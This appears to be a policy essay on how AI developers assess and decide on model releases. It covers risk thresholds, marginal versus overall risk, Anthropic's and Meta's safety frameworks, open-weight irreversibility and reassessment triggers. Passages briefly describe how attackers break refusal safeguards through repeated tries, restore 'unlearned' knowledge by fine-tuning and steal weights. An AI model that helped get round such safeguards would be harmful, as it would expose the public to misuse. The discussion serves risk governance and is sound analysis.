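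The dispute shows that an assessor shouldn't treat a contract as a permanent feature of the deployment environment, though a single case can't show how often governments will reject a developer's restrictions. The appeals court was ruling on the Pentagon's authority, not on whether the prohibited uses would be safe. Suppose a model's expected harm is $2 million a year with a restriction and $20 million without it. If there is a 25% chance that the developer will have to give up the restriction, the expected harm is $6.5 million, more than three times the figure in an assessment that assumes the restriction will last.

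## Deciding on release when surroundings differ and change

Before a company can use an estimate of $6.5 million a year in expected harm to decide whether to release a model, someone has to decide how much harm is too much. Most AI companies avoid that decision by relying on capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose adding risk thresholds, which limit the estimated likelihood and severity of harm.

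Other industries already use risk limits. In Britain's nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators generally have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide it was acceptable all along.

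Applying a risk threshold requires information about a model's surroundings. Suppose a government will accept at most $50 million a year in extra losses from one model's help with a type of fraud. Suppose also that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with the model, and each success costs victims $1 million. The model reaches the limit if it raises the success rate by 5 percentage points. If a recession doubles the number of attempts, an increase of 2.5 points is enough to reach the limit. A company could base a capability threshold on the 5-point figure, but that threshold would be too lax once attempts doubled.

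Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use risk thresholds to help set them. Risk estimates are still unreliable, partly because companies and governments each have only some of the information needed.

Companies have made little progress on risk thresholds since then. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria and found that none expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept.

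### Marginal and overall risk

Overall risk is the total risk from a model, or from AI generally, regardless of what others have already released. Marginal risk is the risk that one release adds, given the models and tools already available. Suppose 300 fraudsters would succeed with a new model's help, but 290 of them would have succeeded with a rival's model. The overall risk includes all 300, while the marginal risk includes only the ten who would otherwise have failed.

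Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of how much risk open-weight models add.
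5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

The second, third and fifth steps require facts about the environment, so testing the model alone isn't enough to complete the procedure. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

The result also depends on the baseline, as in uplift studies. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline included rivals' expected releases, each company might behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

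Small increases can also add up. Suppose fraud costs a country $100 million a year, and a rule allows any release that adds less than 20% to current losses. If ten releases in a row each add 15%, the rule allows all of them, and annual losses rise to about $405 million.

| Release | Increase | Added annual losses | Total annual losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 15% | $15m | $115m |
| 4th | 15% | $23m | $175m |
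| 7th | 15% | $35m | $266m |
| 10th | 15% | $53m | $405m |

All ten releases comply with the rule, yet losses quadruple. If the country can absorb only $250 million a year, the seventh release pushes losses past that amount. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A limit of $20 million in added losses per release would stop the fourth release, but its developer could split the improvement into two smaller releases.

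Marginal risk is still useful for judging whether withholding a particular model would prevent much harm. If an equally capable rival is freely available, withholding the model may prevent almost no harm. But only a limit on overall risk can stop losses from accumulating, and someone then has to divide that limit among competing developers, which no developer has the authority to do.

### Anthropic's risk reports

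Anthropic gave this problem as its main reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep the risk from its models acceptable. They also contained an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces its history. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version let the company weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

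Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Version 3 therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic had made three revisions by the end of May (Anthropic, 2026), and a fourth took effect on July 8.

Under the July version, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, the report estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, which the company calls absolute risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if it adds little to the risk rivals' models already pose.

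If the risk from such systems across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, the report must also compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

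Three commitments depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
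| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards, even though Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for the rewrite. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't promised to.

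### GovAI researchers' qualified approval

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in a personal capacity, at first reacted rather negatively. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments to act. Publishing a report that acknowledges an unacceptable risk but justifies the release is unlikely to have the same effect.

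They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adopting comparable reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Anthropic still judges most of its own progress.

Their view became more favorable after a closer reading. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause in practice, and they prefer an honest account of its constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep. If the company had kept the old promise and used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They also value the reports for covering internal models, and note that Anthropic hasn't lowered its existing protections.

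This is a good argument for admitting that the old promise was weak, but the new policy is useful only if the reports are candid. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. An April revision partly addressed this by letting the Trust request a review at other times. METR's critical reviews of the August report show that outsiders can find serious weaknesses in it, but outsiders can't stop a release.

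### Meta's release tests

Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* introduced the company's first framework in February 2025. The framework's test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, such as a cheap, automated attack on a company's network. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced it in April 2026 and lists the main changes.

| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
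| Main test | Would the model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario? | Would it "substantially contribute to" one? |
| Meaning, in Meta's current definitions | The model is an essential controlling factor | The model is a material factor |
| Response to high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Response to critical risk | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |

Under the old test, if two companies' models could each help a gang break into hospitals, neither model would uniquely enable the attack, so neither might reach the threshold. The new test can cover both. Meta also now compares several cyber scenarios with what would be feasible without the most advanced AI, so a rival's release doesn't automatically raise the baseline. Meta still uses the older wording in one part of the critical threshold, for risks it can't reduce in the planned form of release.

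Models can therefore reach the high threshold more easily, but a model that reaches it can now be released if its safeguards work. For biological risks, Meta's illustrative standard is that a model responds safely to at least 80% of test requests, and to at least 40% when testers use typical methods of attack. At the 40% minimum, an attacker with three independent tries would get an unsafe answer about 94% of the time. The real figure could be lower, since a model that refuses a request under one attack may also refuse it under others. Meta may also raise the standard where the capabilities or the setting increase the risk. But a refusal rate alone doesn't measure how many people will keep trying, or what they could do with an answer.

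### Do companies track risks outside the model?

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies on, among other criteria, whether they monitor changes in external risk, such as attackers' growing abilities or the falling cost of getting dangerous performance out of a model. Google DeepMind scored 50%, Meta scored 25%, and the other ten scored between 0% and 10%.

Even the best scores were given for fairly weak commitments. Google DeepMind earned its score for considering "model independent information", but one example of this was the company's own progress in speeding up AI research. Meta earned its score for recognising that money may become less of an obstacle to misuse. An assessor would not learn from either commitment that a country had closed its cyber response team.

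The grades cover published documents, which may not match what companies do internally. The grades for Anthropic and Meta also apply to frameworks the companies have since replaced. Both might now score somewhat higher, because Anthropic now has to compare itself with rivals in some circumstances, and Meta promises to study how a dangerous cyber capability would affect real attackers and defenders, considering their skill, funding and motivation. Neither new framework commits the company to regular checks on wars, hospital capacity or the state of national defences.

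### A release that nobody can reverse

The lack of such checks matters most for open-weight models. A developer that hosts a model can change the safeguards or withdraw access if problems emerge. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer do this for copies that others have downloaded, whatever environment they end up in.

Suppose a model adds $10 million a year of harm in peacetime and $200 million in a year of war, and the chance of war is 5% each year. The expected harm is $19.5 million a year, nearly twice the estimate from an assessment that considers only peacetime. Over five years, the chance of at least one year of war is about 23%. If war began, the company could restrict the model if it had kept it on its own servers, but not if it had published the weights.

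Marginal-risk comparisons can also go out of date. An open-weight model may add little risk while a hosted rival offers the same capability. If the rival later blocks dangerous requests, the open-weight model becomes the easier way to get that help, and its marginal risk rises when it is too late to withhold the model. But when much better models appear, criminals may stop using the old one, so its marginal risk can fall while the overall risk from AI increases.

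Attackers will also keep improving their tools. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the model developer's, and a single release reaches all of them. The best-equipped groups can modify the weights in ways the model developer didn't test. Researchers have trained a model on as few as ten unrelated examples and restored knowledge it had supposedly "unlearned." Removing dangerous material from the data before training seems to give longer-lasting protection, but it doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous document that someone supplies later.

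If a developer fixes a flaw in an open-weight model, people running copies can choose whether to install the new version, and criminals have no reason to. Developers should therefore assess open-weight models against plausible worse conditions, such as stronger tools and weaker defences, and release them only if the risk would still be acceptable. This would delay some useful models, including ones that could help defenders.

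Hosting keeps a release reversible only while the weights remain secret. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's policy now recommends that the industry protect weights against theft by state-level attackers, but no longer promises that the company will achieve this alone. An assessor of a hosted model therefore also has to estimate the chance that the weights will be stolen.

### Restricting access by place, user or time

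A company that hosts a model can offer different versions in different circumstances. It could limit political persuasion in a country just before an election, or give security teams a new model a month before everyone else so they can fix flaws. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from filters that apply to the general public.

Country limits are hard to enforce because people can disguise their location, borrow an account or buy access from a reseller. Suppose a blocked country has 100,000 ordinary users and 50 criminals, and the criminals try harder to get around the block. If it stops 90% of the ordinary users but only 20% of the criminals, 90,000 people lose a useful tool and 40 criminals still have it.

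Blocking a model in a country with weak cyber defences does little to protect residents if criminals elsewhere can still use it to attack them, and it may deprive the country's own security staff of a tool for finding flaws. Regional limits are more suitable when the user and the victim are in the same place, for example when a local power company might give an agent more control than its staff can supervise.

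Blocking a country treats everyone there as a risk because of conditions they may have had no part in creating. Vetting individual users is more precise, but it is also unfair, because a small clinic may lack the documents or staff to prove its identity and purpose as easily as a large bank can. A fair system would tell applicants why they were refused, let them appeal, and set a date for reviewing any regional limit.

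### What should trigger a new assessment

A release decision should specify which changes would reopen it. The table suggests six.

| Change | What to reassess | Who may notice first |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or training methods | What the model can now do | Developers and outside researchers |
| Wider permissions | How much damage a mistake or sabotage could cause | The organisation using the model |
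| A serious incident | Whether the assessment missed a scenario or underestimated its probability | Victims, the developer or the police |
| Conflict | The number of attackers, and how well institutions can respond | Governments and aid organisations |
| Loss of a defence, such as a response team | The chance that attacks succeed and the damage they do | The team's former partners |
| A rival's release | Marginal risk, which may fall, and overall risk, which may rise | The whole industry |

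Existing rules mostly cover changes to the model or its use. Meta promises to update a report promptly after a major incident or when a model gains affordances, such as when Meta publishes the model's weights. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after material changes to training, tools or the form of release. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

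None of these rules clearly requires a new assessment when a war begins or a country loses a defence. Anthropic's regular reports could cover such a change, but one that happened just after a report's cut-off date might go unreported for about seven months. The cut-off can be 30 days before publication, and the next report may appear six months later.

Triggers should also be set low enough to allow time to act. In the fraud example, suppose the model raises the success rate by 3 points, which adds $30 million of losses, and the limit is $50 million. Added losses would reach the limit if the number of attempts rose by two thirds. The assessor could set the trigger at a rise of one third, when added losses would be $40 million. A much lower trigger might produce so many false alarms that staff stopped taking them seriously.

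A trigger also needs a deadline and an interim measure, or the developer can leave the model unchanged while it studies the problem. For a hosted model, the developer could restore the previous permissions until the review ends. For an open-weight model, the developer can warn defenders, help them repair weaknesses and ask download sites to remove dangerous versions, but existing copies will remain in use.

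### Convenient assumptions

The more an assessment depends on the environment, the more assumptions a developer can choose. In the fraud example, suppose the evidence supports anywhere from 500 to 2,000 attempts a year, a rise of 2 to 5 percentage points in the success rate, and damage of $0.5 million to $2 million per success. The lowest values give extra losses of $5 million a year, and the highest give $200 million. A developer could defend each low value individually and conclude that the model was well below the $50 million limit.

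Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. The policies also leave them plenty of room to do so. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development. They also warn that standards could fall across the industry if companies measure their risk against one another.

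Even a reasonable change can be hard for outsiders to judge. In July, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research doesn't apply if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress steady, explaining that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. The reason is coherent, but the change also makes it harder for a model to reach a threshold that can trigger outside review.

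Fixed rules have the same problem, because capability thresholds also depend on assumptions that become outdated. A company that would have to pause at a threshold also has a reason to deny reaching it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic made this argument for its own rewrite. The argument is correct, although it suits the company.

The better remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the assumptions. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, so that it is harder for any one of them to skew the overall risk estimate. They also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. A government could estimate the attackers and defences, the developer could supply the test results, and an independent reviewer could combine them. Both the government and the developer should have to publish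 their ranges where security allows, because a government that wants its companies to win a technological race may also prefer convenient assumptions.
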